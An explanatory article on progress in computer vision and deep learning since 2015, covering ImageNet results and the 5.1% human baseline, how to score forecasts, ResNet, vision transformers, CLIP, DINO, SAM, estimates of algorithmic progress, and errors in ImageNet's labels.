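# Progress in computer vision and deep learning since 2015, and what it shows about earlier forecasts

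## What could computers see in 2015, and how is a forecast scored?

Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video, such as which objects are present, where they are and how they move. Since 2012 researchers have relied mainly on deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data so that they learn features programmers would otherwise have to specify. In 2015 the best of these systems matched a person on one test, labeling photographs. By 2026 vision systems could describe a scene in sentences, track objects through video and drive taxis with nobody at the wheel.

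Many people predicted when this progress would happen. Company executives announced when self-driving cars would arrive, researchers answered surveys about when machines would match human skills, and a few commentators bet money. Checking these forecasts requires knowing what the systems of 2015 could do and what counts as a correct forecast.

### Labels, boxes and outlines

Suppose a photograph of a street shows a bus, three pedestrians, a dog and a traffic light. A classification program names the image as a whole, for instance "bus", and need not locate anything. A detection program must draw a labeled box around every object of the listed kinds, so each pedestrian needs a separate box. A segmentation program assigns every pixel to an object or a surface, which gives the outline of each pedestrian and the shape of the road.

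Scoring detection requires a rule for how closely a predicted box must fit the true one. The usual rule divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and accepts the prediction if the result is at least 0.5. If the true box around a pedestrian is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, a predicted box of the same size but 10 pixels too far left shares 4,000 pixels out of a combined 6,000. That gives 0.67, so the box counts as a hit. A box 25 pixels too far left shares 2,500 out of 7,500, or 0.33, and counts as a false alarm. Contest organisers combine the share of objects found and the share of boxes that were correct into one score, average precision, which is 100% for a perfect detector.

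By this measure detection was still poor, and the headlines of 2015 were about classification. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), a Google team's account of its winning entry in that year's main vision contest, reports a mean average precision of 43.9% over 200 kinds of object. The previous year's winner scored 22.6%. For segmentation, a large dataset of everyday scenes, COCO, had only just become available, with 2.5 million objects outlined by hand (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

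### From pixels to a label

The leading classifiers were convolutional networks, neural networks that apply the same small filters across the whole image. AlexNet, built at the University of Toronto in 2012, set the pattern for them. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 paper, describes AlexNet layer by layer.

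A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. AlexNet takes in a square of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers. Each of the 96 filters in its first layer is a block of 11 by 11 by 3 weights. The network places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each of the 363 weights by the number beneath it and adds up the products. A large total means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern, which might be an edge between dark and light at a particular angle. The network then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation, until it has a 55-by-55 map of where the pattern occurs in the image. Because the network uses the same filter at every position, it doesn't have to learn the pattern separately for each part of the image, which keeps the number of weights manageable.

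The network sets negative totals to zero and, after some layers, shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The second layer runs filters over the first layer's maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners or textures. Later layers combine these patterns, which by the fifth layer may be as specific as a wheel. Three final layers, in which every unit connects to all the units in the previous layer, turn the maps into 1,000 scores, one per category. A formula then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

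Nobody writes the filters by hand. AlexNet has 60 million weights, and most start as small random numbers. During training the program feeds in a labelled photograph and computes a loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. If p is 0.1 the loss is about 2.3; if p is 0.9 it is about 0.1. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back from the output to the input and calculates, for every weight w, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

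w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice, the program averages over a batch of images before each step and goes through the 1.2 million training photographs many times. For AlexNet, this took five to six days on two graphics cards.

Several groups had worked with backpropagation in the 1980s. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute the disappointing early results to a shortage of labelled data and computing power, and recall that most vision researchers still believed a vision system needed careful hand design.

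### The ImageNet contest

The labelled data came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li, Jia Deng and others presented in 2009. Li and Deng (2017) report in *Where have we been?* that 49,000 online workers from 167 countries cleaned up the labels. A yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs and then had them label 100,000 others, whose correct labels the organisers kept secret.

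The ranking used top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the system's five best guesses. Five guesses are fairer than one because a street photograph may contain a bus, a dog and a traffic light, but the official label names only one.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | Convolutional network, 8 layers |
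| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Several convolutional networks, averaged |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | Convolutional networks, 22 layers |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | Convolutional networks, up to 152 layers |

The results up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues' list of entries trained only on the contest's own data. With additional ImageNet pictures, AlexNet reached 15.3%, the figure its makers usually quote, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Other teams followed AlexNet's example, and in 2013 the vast majority of entrants used convolutional networks. The 2015 result comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), in which a Microsoft team made very deep networks trainable with residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output.

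These scores are for elaborate contest entries, and a single network applied once to each picture did worse. Google's 2014 entry averaged the outputs of seven networks, each applied to 144 different crops of every photograph. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* also reports an error of 10.07% for one network on one crop.

### Where the 5.1% human error came from

Andrej Karpathy, then at the Stanford laboratory that ran the contest, wanted to know how well a person would do on the same task. He writes in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) that he considered paying online workers or students, then held a labelling session with colleagues who knew the dataset. The task was too hard even after he cut the list from 1,000 categories to about 100. People kept overlooking the right category, and error rates reached 13 to 15%.

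So he labelled the images himself. His screen showed a test photograph beside the full list of categories, each with 13 example pictures, and he picked five categories for each photograph. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at roughly one a minute. His error was 5.1%. GoogLeNet's error on the same 1,500 images was 6.8%, or about 102 mistakes to his 76. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, had an error of 12.0%. Russakovsky and colleagues published both annotators' results, and the 5.1% figure became known as the human error rate.

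Karpathy's task was harder than that of the workers who labelled ImageNet, which helps explain why his answers did not always match their labels. The workers had answered a yes-or-no question about each picture, such as whether it showed a Border terrier. Karpathy had to choose among 1,000 categories, including more than 120 kinds of dog. Fine distinctions like those between dog breeds accounted for 37% of his errors, and in another 24% he had not realised that the right category was on the list. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, whereas Karpathy made no errors of that kind.

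In February 2015 Kaiming He and three Microsoft colleagues reported a top-5 error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), and described it as the first published instance of surpassing humans on this challenge. (The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) instead credits ResNet, which came ten months later.) Google announced a slightly lower error within days. Johnson (2015), in *Microsoft, Google Beat Humans at Image Recognition*, added image recognition to a list of human defeats that already included chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The text of VentureBeat's *Microsoft researchers say their newest deep learning system beats humans and Google* was more careful than its headline, and specified "by one metric".

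"Better than human" was thus true in a narrow sense. On one dataset, the system beat one diligent person by a margin equal to two or three photographs in 1,500. The Microsoft researchers wrote that machines still made obvious errors in cases that are trivial for humans. Jian Sun, one of the four, gave an example in Eckel's *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, the company's own announcement. He said people have no trouble telling a sheep from a cow, while computers were imperfect at this but better than people at telling breeds of sheep apart.

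Karpathy responded that month that human accuracy "lives on a tradeoff curve" between effort and error, with his 5.1% as one point on it. He thought a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%. The date when machines overtook people therefore depends on which people they are compared with. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports a median score of 81% correct for five untrained volunteers, a level AlexNet passed in 2012. Machines passed Karpathy in February 2015, but it took until 2020 for them to pass the best of the five trained labellers tested with corrected labels in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020).

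### How to score a forecast

Suppose someone had predicted in 2011 that machines would match people on ImageNet by the end of 2014. Machines matched untrained volunteers by that deadline, but didn't match Karpathy until a few weeks after it, so whether the prediction came true depends on which standard is used. Forecasters avoid such disputes by writing resolution criteria in advance, which are rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. Good criteria specify the test, the threshold, the deadline and the source that will be used to judge the result. Many predictions about technology specify none of these, so whoever checks them later has to choose an interpretation, and may choose a generous or a hostile one.

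Forecasts about technology often give a date, which is often a median. A forecaster's median is the date by which he or she gives the event an even chance of happening. In a survey, the word usually refers to the middle answer, with half the respondents earlier and half later. A forecaster whose median is 2025 thinks the event is as likely to happen after 2025, or never, as it is to happen by then. If it happens in 2027, the forecast has not failed in any strong sense, but it would have failed badly if the same person had given a 95% chance by 2025. Readers need to know how widely the forecaster spread the probability before they can call a forecast wrong, and many published predictions give only the one date.

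When forecasters state probabilities, we can check their calibration, meaning how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes at least dozens of forecasts, because one outcome is little evidence about the forecaster. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. If half of a set of events happen, someone who gave each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely.

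The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that at the start of 2015 two people had given probabilities for two events: that the 2015 ImageNet winner would have a top-5 error below 5%, and that the 2017 winner would have one below 1%. The 2015 winner's error was 3.57%, so the first event happened, but the 2017 winner's error was 2.25%, so the second did not.

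- Forecaster A said 90% and 20%: ((0.9 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.01 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.025
- Forecaster B said 60% and 50%: ((0.6 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.16 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.205

A did much better than B. Saying 50% to everything scores 0.25, so B did only slightly better than that. Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply. If A had given 90% to the second event as well, that forecast alone would have scored 0.81 and raised A's average to 0.41, worse than B's. A median date given on its own amounts to a 50% forecast that the event will happen by that date, so it scores 0.25 whatever happens.

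### Laboratory results, products and wide use

A forecast can also refer to different stages of the same technology. Microsoft's 4.94% was a laboratory result, a score reached under controlled conditions. A product on sale must also work for customers, at a price they will pay, on whatever input they give it. Eckel mentions one that already existed in February 2015, a feature of Microsoft's online storage service that grouped users' photographs under headings such as "dogs" and "beach". Wide use is measured by numbers such as the share of photographs sorted this way or the share of car journeys with no human driver. Years can pass between one stage and the next, and a technology may stall at any of them. The forecast "by 2020 we will have self-driving cars" may refer to a demonstration on a closed road, a car in a showroom or half the traffic in a city.

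For cars, at least, there is a standard vocabulary: the standards body SAE defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car does all the driving and needs no human to take over, but only within set limits, such as a particular part of a city or fair weather. A Level 5 car could do the same anywhere a person could drive. A forecast of Level 5 cars by a given year can therefore fail even if robotaxis, which carry passengers with no human driver in the car, are operating commercially at Level 4 that year.

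## How did the methods change after 2015, and what drove the gains?

In 2015 a vision system was usually a convolutional network trained on labelled photographs to choose from a fixed list of categories. Over the next decade researchers made networks much deeper, found an alternative to convolution, and learned to train on images with web captions or no labels. They also used far more computing power, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better ideas.

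### Residual connections

When He and colleagues trained plain networks on ImageNet, the 34-layer network's first guess was wrong on 28.54% of test pictures, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer network. The deeper network also did worse on the photographs it had trained on, which rules out overfitting (memorising the training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones). This was unexpected because adding 16 layers that pass their input along unchanged to a trained 18-layer network produces a 34-layer network that gives exactly the same answers. Training a 34-layer network should therefore find a solution at least that good.

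Their remedy was to give every group of two or three layers a shortcut. If x stands for the numbers entering the group and F(x) for what its layers compute from them, the group passes on

output = F(x) + x

The layers now learn only the change to make to x. If the best change is none, training can push the weights towards zero, which the Microsoft team expected to be easier than making several layers reproduce their input exactly. The shortcuts added no weights, yet the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's error barely changed.

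He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out why this helps at great depth. Each group adds its own contribution to what it receives, so the numbers leaving the last group, xₙ, equal the numbers entering any earlier group, xₖ, plus the sum of everything the groups in between computed. During training the error signal travels the other way, and for a loss L the calculation becomes

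∂L/∂xₖ = ∂L/∂xₙ · (1 + ∂(sum of the F terms)/∂xₖ)

In a plain network, the gradient is multiplied by every layer's weights on its way back to the early layers, and a long chain of these multiplications can shrink it to almost nothing. In a residual network, each block adds its input to its output, which adds 1 to the block's derivative. This lets the gradient reach the early layers however small the weights are.

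He and colleagues tested this by altering the shortcuts of a 110-layer network, which has 54 of them. Halving the signal on every shortcut leaves about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of it after all 54. In one version, this raised the error on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, from 6.61% to 12.35%. In another, the network failed to train. Putting a learned filter on each shortcut gave an error of 12.22%, although the filters could in principle have learned to pass the signal through unchanged. The network was therefore capable of a good solution, but training didn't find it. With unaltered shortcuts, the team trained a 1,001-layer network to an error of 4.62%.

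The 2015 experiments only partly support the common explanation that residual connections work by curing vanishing gradients, error signals that fade before they reach the early layers. The plain networks, which lacked these connections, already rescaled each layer's outputs to prevent fading, and their gradients looked healthy when He and colleagues measured them. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the cause open. Residual connections worked nonetheless, and nearly every large network since has used them, including the language models behind chatbots. The method didn't depend on heavier computing either. The 152-layer ResNet needed 11.3 billion multiplications per image, against 19.6 billion for VGG-19, a leading 19-layer network from the year before.

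### Images as sequences of patches

The next big change came from the transformer, which Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017. It takes in a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers representing a word or part of a word. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it directly to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their vision transformer cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide. Each patch holds 768 numbers, three colour values for each of its 256 pixels. The network multiplies these by learned weights to produce a token, then adds numbers that encode the patch's position, because the calculation that follows would otherwise not depend on where the patches lie.

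That calculation is called attention. The network computes three lists of numbers from each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a patch's query with the keys of all 196 patches and converts the results into weights that add up to one. The patch's updated token is based on the weighted average of all the values. Even in the first layer, a patch showing a dog's ear can thus draw on the patch showing its tail. A convolutional network needs several layers to connect distant parts of a picture because its filters are small. Each attention calculation takes 196 × 196 = 38,416 comparisons. An image twice as wide and twice as tall has 784 patches and needs about 615,000.

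Convolution builds in the useful assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer has to learn both from examples. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, the early ones did somewhat worse than comparable ResNets. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that after training on far larger collections, the biggest of which was a private Google set of about 300 million images, they matched the best convolutional networks and took substantially less computing to train. But convolution remained competitive. In 2022 a team at Meta and Berkeley modernised ResNet with design choices borrowed from transformers and got results as good as those of vision transformers of similar size.

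### Training on captions

A network with 1,000 outputs can only sort images into 1,000 categories. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed set of categories. OpenAI gathered 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text and trained two networks together on them. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. A high similarity score between the two lists should mean that the text belongs to the image.

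Contrastive training teaches the networks to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Each step uses a batch of 32,768 images and their captions. The program computes each image's similarity to every caption in the batch and turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is −log p, as in AlexNet's training, but p is now the probability given to the image's own caption. The program then does the same for each caption against every image, and adjusts both networks.

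To label a photograph with CLIP, a user writes a sentence for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a bus" and "a photo of a tram", and CLIP picks the sentence with the highest similarity score to the photograph. Suppose the bus sentence scores 0.28 and the tram sentence 0.25. CLIP multiplies scores by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so the difference becomes 3 and the odds in favour of the bus are e³, or about 20 to 1. Adding a category takes one more sentence, whereas a 2015 system would have needed hundreds of labelled examples and another round of training.

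CLIP learned from 400 million captions, many of which mention objects such as buses and trams, though it was never given these objects as categories. The common claim that it recognises things it was never trained on is therefore imprecise. It could fail badly on things with few examples on the web. On handwritten digits, for example, the original CLIP did worse than a simple statistical method applied to the raw pixels.

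### Training without any text

Captions rarely describe everything in a picture, and many images, such as satellite photographs, have none. Self-supervised training needs no human descriptions because it uses a task built from the images themselves. In DINO, which Facebook's researchers published in 2021, the program cuts several large and small crops from one photograph and alters their colours. One network, the teacher, processes only the large crops. A second, the student, processes all of them and is trained to produce the same output as the teacher. If the teacher is given a whole dog and the student only a paw, the student has to learn to associate the two in order to match the teacher's output.

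The teacher starts with no knowledge of its own. After each step its weights move slightly towards the student's:

w(teacher) ← 0.996 · w(teacher) + 0.004 · w(student)

Both networks could meet the training objective without learning anything useful by giving the same output for every picture. DINO prevents this by subtracting the teacher's average output, which keeps any single answer from dominating, and by sharpening the remaining differences, which keeps the teacher's output from becoming uniform. After training, the network's attention weights often traced the outlines of objects, although it had been trained without any hand-drawn outlines.

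DINOv2 followed in 2023 and was trained on 142 million selected images. DINOv3, released in 2025, was trained on 1.7 billion images, and its largest network has 7 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as AlexNet had. Developers usually leave such a network unchanged and train a small addition for their own task, such as estimating the distance to what each pixel shows.

### Outlines on request

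Segmentation programs were once limited, as classifiers were, to the kinds of object on a fixed list. Meta's Segment Anything Model, or SAM (2023), outlines whatever the user points to. A large vision transformer processes the image once. A much smaller network then combines the result with the user's click or rough box and returns an outline in a fraction of a second. A click on a shirt could refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it, so SAM proposes three outlines and estimates how good each one is.

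Nobody had enough outlines to train such a system, so Meta used early versions of the model to make them. Annotators corrected the model's attempts and the team retrained it on the corrections, until it could outline objects without help. The resulting dataset has 1.1 billion outlines in 11 million images, about 440 times as many as COCO.

SAM 2 (2024) extended this to video. It keeps a memory of earlier frames, so a user can click on an object once and the model will follow it even when something briefly hides it. SAM 3 (November 2025) accepts a short typed phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines and tracks every matching object in view. It estimates whether the object is present separately from where it is, which helps it avoid outlining a lookalike when there is no school bus.

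### Vision inside language models

Multimodal language models, which take in pictures as well as text, now do much everyday image work. Researchers in Wisconsin and at Microsoft built a simple one, the open model LLaVA, in 2023. In LLaVA, CLIP's image network turns a photograph into 256 lists of numbers, one per patch. A layer of learned weights converts each list into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted lists, followed by the user's question, and generates an answer one word at a time. Training again uses −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next word.

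LLaVA reused two networks that others had trained at great expense, so it needed only a small new part. The leading companies publish few details of their current models, but some train theirs on pictures and text together from the start. A single model of this kind can classify a photograph, read a receipt and explain a chart, while a developer in 2015 would have needed a separate system for each. Specialised networks are still better when a product needs exact outlines or very fast answers.

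### How much came from better methods?

One way to measure progress in methods is to track how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose AlexNet's level, 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. They trained a series of networks from published code and counted the arithmetic operations each one used to reach that level. GoogLeNet, the 2014 ImageNet winner, needed 4.3 times fewer than AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer, because it used half as many operations on each pass through the training photographs and needed 22 times fewer passes.

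Over the same seven years, chips that followed Moore's law in its original form, with efficiency doubling every two years, would have become 11 times as efficient. The two gains multiply, so together they would have cut the cost of training a model to AlexNet's level by a factor of about 480.

The 44-fold gain depends on some incidental choices. AlexNet came very close to its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Reducing the size of the training steps smoothly instead of in sudden drops often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. Hernandez and Brown still thought 44 was probably too low as a measure of all progress in methods, because it leaves out the gain from AlexNet itself. Nobody tried scaling up the methods of 2011 until they matched AlexNet, but doing so might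 have taken an enormous amount of computing.

The 11 covers only better chips, and companies were also buying far more of them, so "44 against 11" doesn't show that methods mattered four times as much as computing. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law would account for a factor of 8 over those six years, and larger budgets and longer, more parallel runs would account for the rest. But many of these runs were for games and language, so the growth in vision was smaller.

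### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to account for the growth in computing and data. They collected the published ImageNet accuracy of more than a hundred networks, with estimates of how many operations and images each used in training. They fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on "effective" computing and "effective" data. Effective computing rises with the number of operations and with the calendar year, which stands for better methods. In the fitted formula, one year of progress was equivalent to multiplying the computing by about 2.8.

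Dividing the credit for a gain is awkward because the order matters. Suppose an old method with old computing scores 60%, a new method alone would raise that to 70%, more computing alone would raise it to 65%, and both together give 80%. The new method adds 10 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, takes the average over all possible orders: 12.5 points for the method and 7.5 for the computing. With data as a third factor there are six orders to average. Erdil and Besiroglu obtained these shares, in which ViT-H/14 and ViT-e are large vision transformers:

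| Improvement | Better methods | More computing | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50 (2015) | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 (2020) | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e (2022) | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

Over the whole decade, methods and computing contributed about equally. Methods contributed more in the early years, and after ResNet larger computers and datasets together accounted for about two thirds of the gain. Dataset size here means the number of images, so the formula counts any gain from choosing better images, without adding more, as a gain from methods.

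### What the numbers allow a forecaster to say

Erdil and Besiroglu used the same formula to estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Because halvings compound, the two ends of that interval imply very different total reductions. The table shows the reduction implied by each figure.

| Halving time | Fall in computing needed over 7 years | Time for a 1,000-fold fall |
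|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 2.1 million times | just over 3 years |
| 9 months | about 645 times | 7½ years |
| 25 months | about 10 times | 21 years |

Even rounding changes the upper estimate substantially. The body of the paper gives the fast end as 3.55 months, which would raise the gain from 2.1 million-fold to about 13 million-fold. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain over seven years, which is within the range, towards the slow end.

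Suppose someone in 2022 knew that a certain vision task would be affordable once it took a thousandth of the computing. Counting only better methods and using the central estimate, they would have predicted 2029 or 2030. The interval allows anything from 2025 to 2043, though the extremes are less likely than the middle. Forecasts of AI in general later used the nine-month figure. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, an online forecasting tool, used it as the starting rate of progress in methods, expressed as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

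The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty, because Erdil and Besiroglu had too little data to detect a change in the pace and so assumed it was constant. The halving time depends on the target accuracy. In their formula, it is 7.7 months for a network that gets its first guess right 60% of the time and less than one month at 88%, a level that old methods might never have reached with any amount of computing.

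### Newer estimates, mostly for language

Both studies are now old. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern language models and haven't narrowed the range. The vision interval implies that computing needs halved every 4 to 25 months, which is a fall by a factor of 1.4 to 8 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares several estimates for language models whose error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 a year, and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Three of the estimates it compares, 6, 10 and 20 a year, come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which analyses the progress in three ways. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its figure of 60 by giving some capability levels more weight than others. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better methods reduce the cost of running a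 finished model, as opposed to training it, by a factor of about 3 a year.

Some of this work questions whether one can separate methods from computing at all. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the networks that most researchers used for text before transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with size. It needed about 8 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Most of the other improvements they tested, such as better ways of normalising a layer's outputs, helped by less than a factor of two. Extrapolating to the amount of computing that notable models typically used in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Two changes that help mainly at large scale accounted for 88% of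 the 3,360-fold gain (on a logarithmic scale). These totals are uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the computing used by the 2023 models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports supporting evidence from a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest advances in methods needed large amounts of computing to develop and validate.

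Some newer vision methods improve results without extra computing, while others seem to need more of it. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a small example, in which Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern training techniques cut its error by more than half with no extra computing or data, but a miniature vision transformer given the same computing performed poorly. A forecaster who expects methods to keep improving at the old rate may therefore be assuming, without noticing, that computing budgets will keep growing too.

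Improvements in data also make it harder to tell how much the methods contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on every pairing of a year's model design with a year's public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. They warn that the gain from data may be smaller for large models, which can tolerate more poor data. The published estimates don't include the same comparison for CLIP, DINO or SAM, but each of those systems came with a new dataset as well as a new training method, so some of the gains credited to their design may be due to the data.

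The assumption that progress would be steady has held up worst. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of how well 13 of its models, dating back to 2022, predict a fixed body of unseen computer code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should share this measure, which is the average of −log p over the text, so lower values mean better prediction. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. These figures reflect the combined effect of methods, data and computing, and they concern text rather than images. But a forecast extrapolated from the first four years would have greatly underestimated the improvement in the fifth.

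## How much better did machines get at seeing, and how far can the scores be trusted?

The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010, the first year, to 2.25% in 2017, the last. Whether progress was slowing by then depends on how one graphs it. Early in 2017, a blogger who had charted several areas of AI wrote that image recognition was slowing down because accuracy was rising by fewer percentage points each year. The blogger withdrew the claim after plotting the logarithm of the error, which gave a roughly straight line.

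### Points and halvings

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so yearly gains in percentage points have to shrink as systems approach that limit. Cutting error from 10% to 5% adds five points of accuracy, while cutting it from 5% to 2.5% adds only 2.5, although both halve the number of mistakes. On a scale of −log(error), every halving adds the same amount, about 0.69. The table gives both measures for the contest winners, with the 2010 figure taken from AI Impacts.

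| Year | Top-5 error | Points gained per year | −log(error) | Gain in −log(error) per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | 1.27 | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 1.35 | 0.09 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 2.15 | 0.34 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 2.70 | 0.56 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 3.33 | 0.63 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 3.79 | 0.23 |

Progress in percentage points peaked with AlexNet in 2012 and then tailed off. On a logarithmic scale, however, it was still speeding up in 2015, and the error halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2015. The blogger was therefore right to withdraw the claim for those years. But the last row shows a slowdown on both scales. Extending the 2012–2015 trend would have predicted an error of 1.3% in 2017, but the next halving was taking about three years.

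Faulty labels can produce such a slowdown even when systems keep improving at the same rate. Suppose a system's real errors halve each year, from 2% to 1% to 0.5%, and another 1.5% of the test pictures have labels that no accurate system would predict. The measured error then falls from 3.5% to 2.5% to 2%, and the logarithmic gain drops from 0.34 to 0.22. Somebody had to check ImageNet's labels to find out whether this had happened there.

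### What was wrong with the labels

After the contest ended, researchers kept reporting ImageNet results, usually as top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the system's first guess matches the label. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured 56.5% for AlexNet, 78.3% for the 152-layer ResNet and 82.9% for the best model of 2018. By 2020 a combination of three models had reached 89.0%. Gains since then have been small.

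That 2020 figure comes from *Are we done with ImageNet?*, in which Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the 50,000 photographs that researchers use for these comparisons. Nineteen models proposed labels, and five online workers judged each proposal for the roughly 25,000 photographs on which the models did not all agree with the original label. An answer counted as correct if it matched any of the photograph's new labels. Among the weaker half of the models, one extra point on the old labels went with 0.86 of a point on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half.

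The rest of the gain seems to have come from learning which of several correct answers ImageNet's labels tend to favour, a skill that is no use outside the test. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A system that recognised everything in these photographs and picked one correct answer at random would match the official label about 30% of the time, but two of the strongest models matched it 71% of the time. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that in nearly a third of the pictures with several objects, the official label doesn't name the object people consider the main one.

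*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check so far. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that stands out at first sight. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures have several valid labels. Earlier relabelling projects put that share between 11% and 22%, so the figure depends on how hard the annotators look.

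Their results imply that a perfect labeller would match the old labels at most 91.4% of the time, because the old label is wrong on 4,150 of the 48,114 pictures that fit a category. EVA-02, the strongest of the ten models tested, matches the old labels 91.3% of the time, yet by the new labels it is wrong on 8.6% of the pictures. Both figures can be true only if EVA-02 gave the same wrong answer as the old label on at least 1,370 or so of those 4,150 pictures. With 1,000 categories to choose from, that many shared errors cannot be luck. Presumably the training labels, which came from the same process, contain the same systematic mistakes.

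When Volkov and colleagues switched to the new labels, the score of GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a specialised classifier, rose by only 0.05 points. On pictures with a single valid label where the old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. The old labels therefore made the lead of specialised classifiers over multimodal models look larger than it was, though the specialised classifiers still did better overall.

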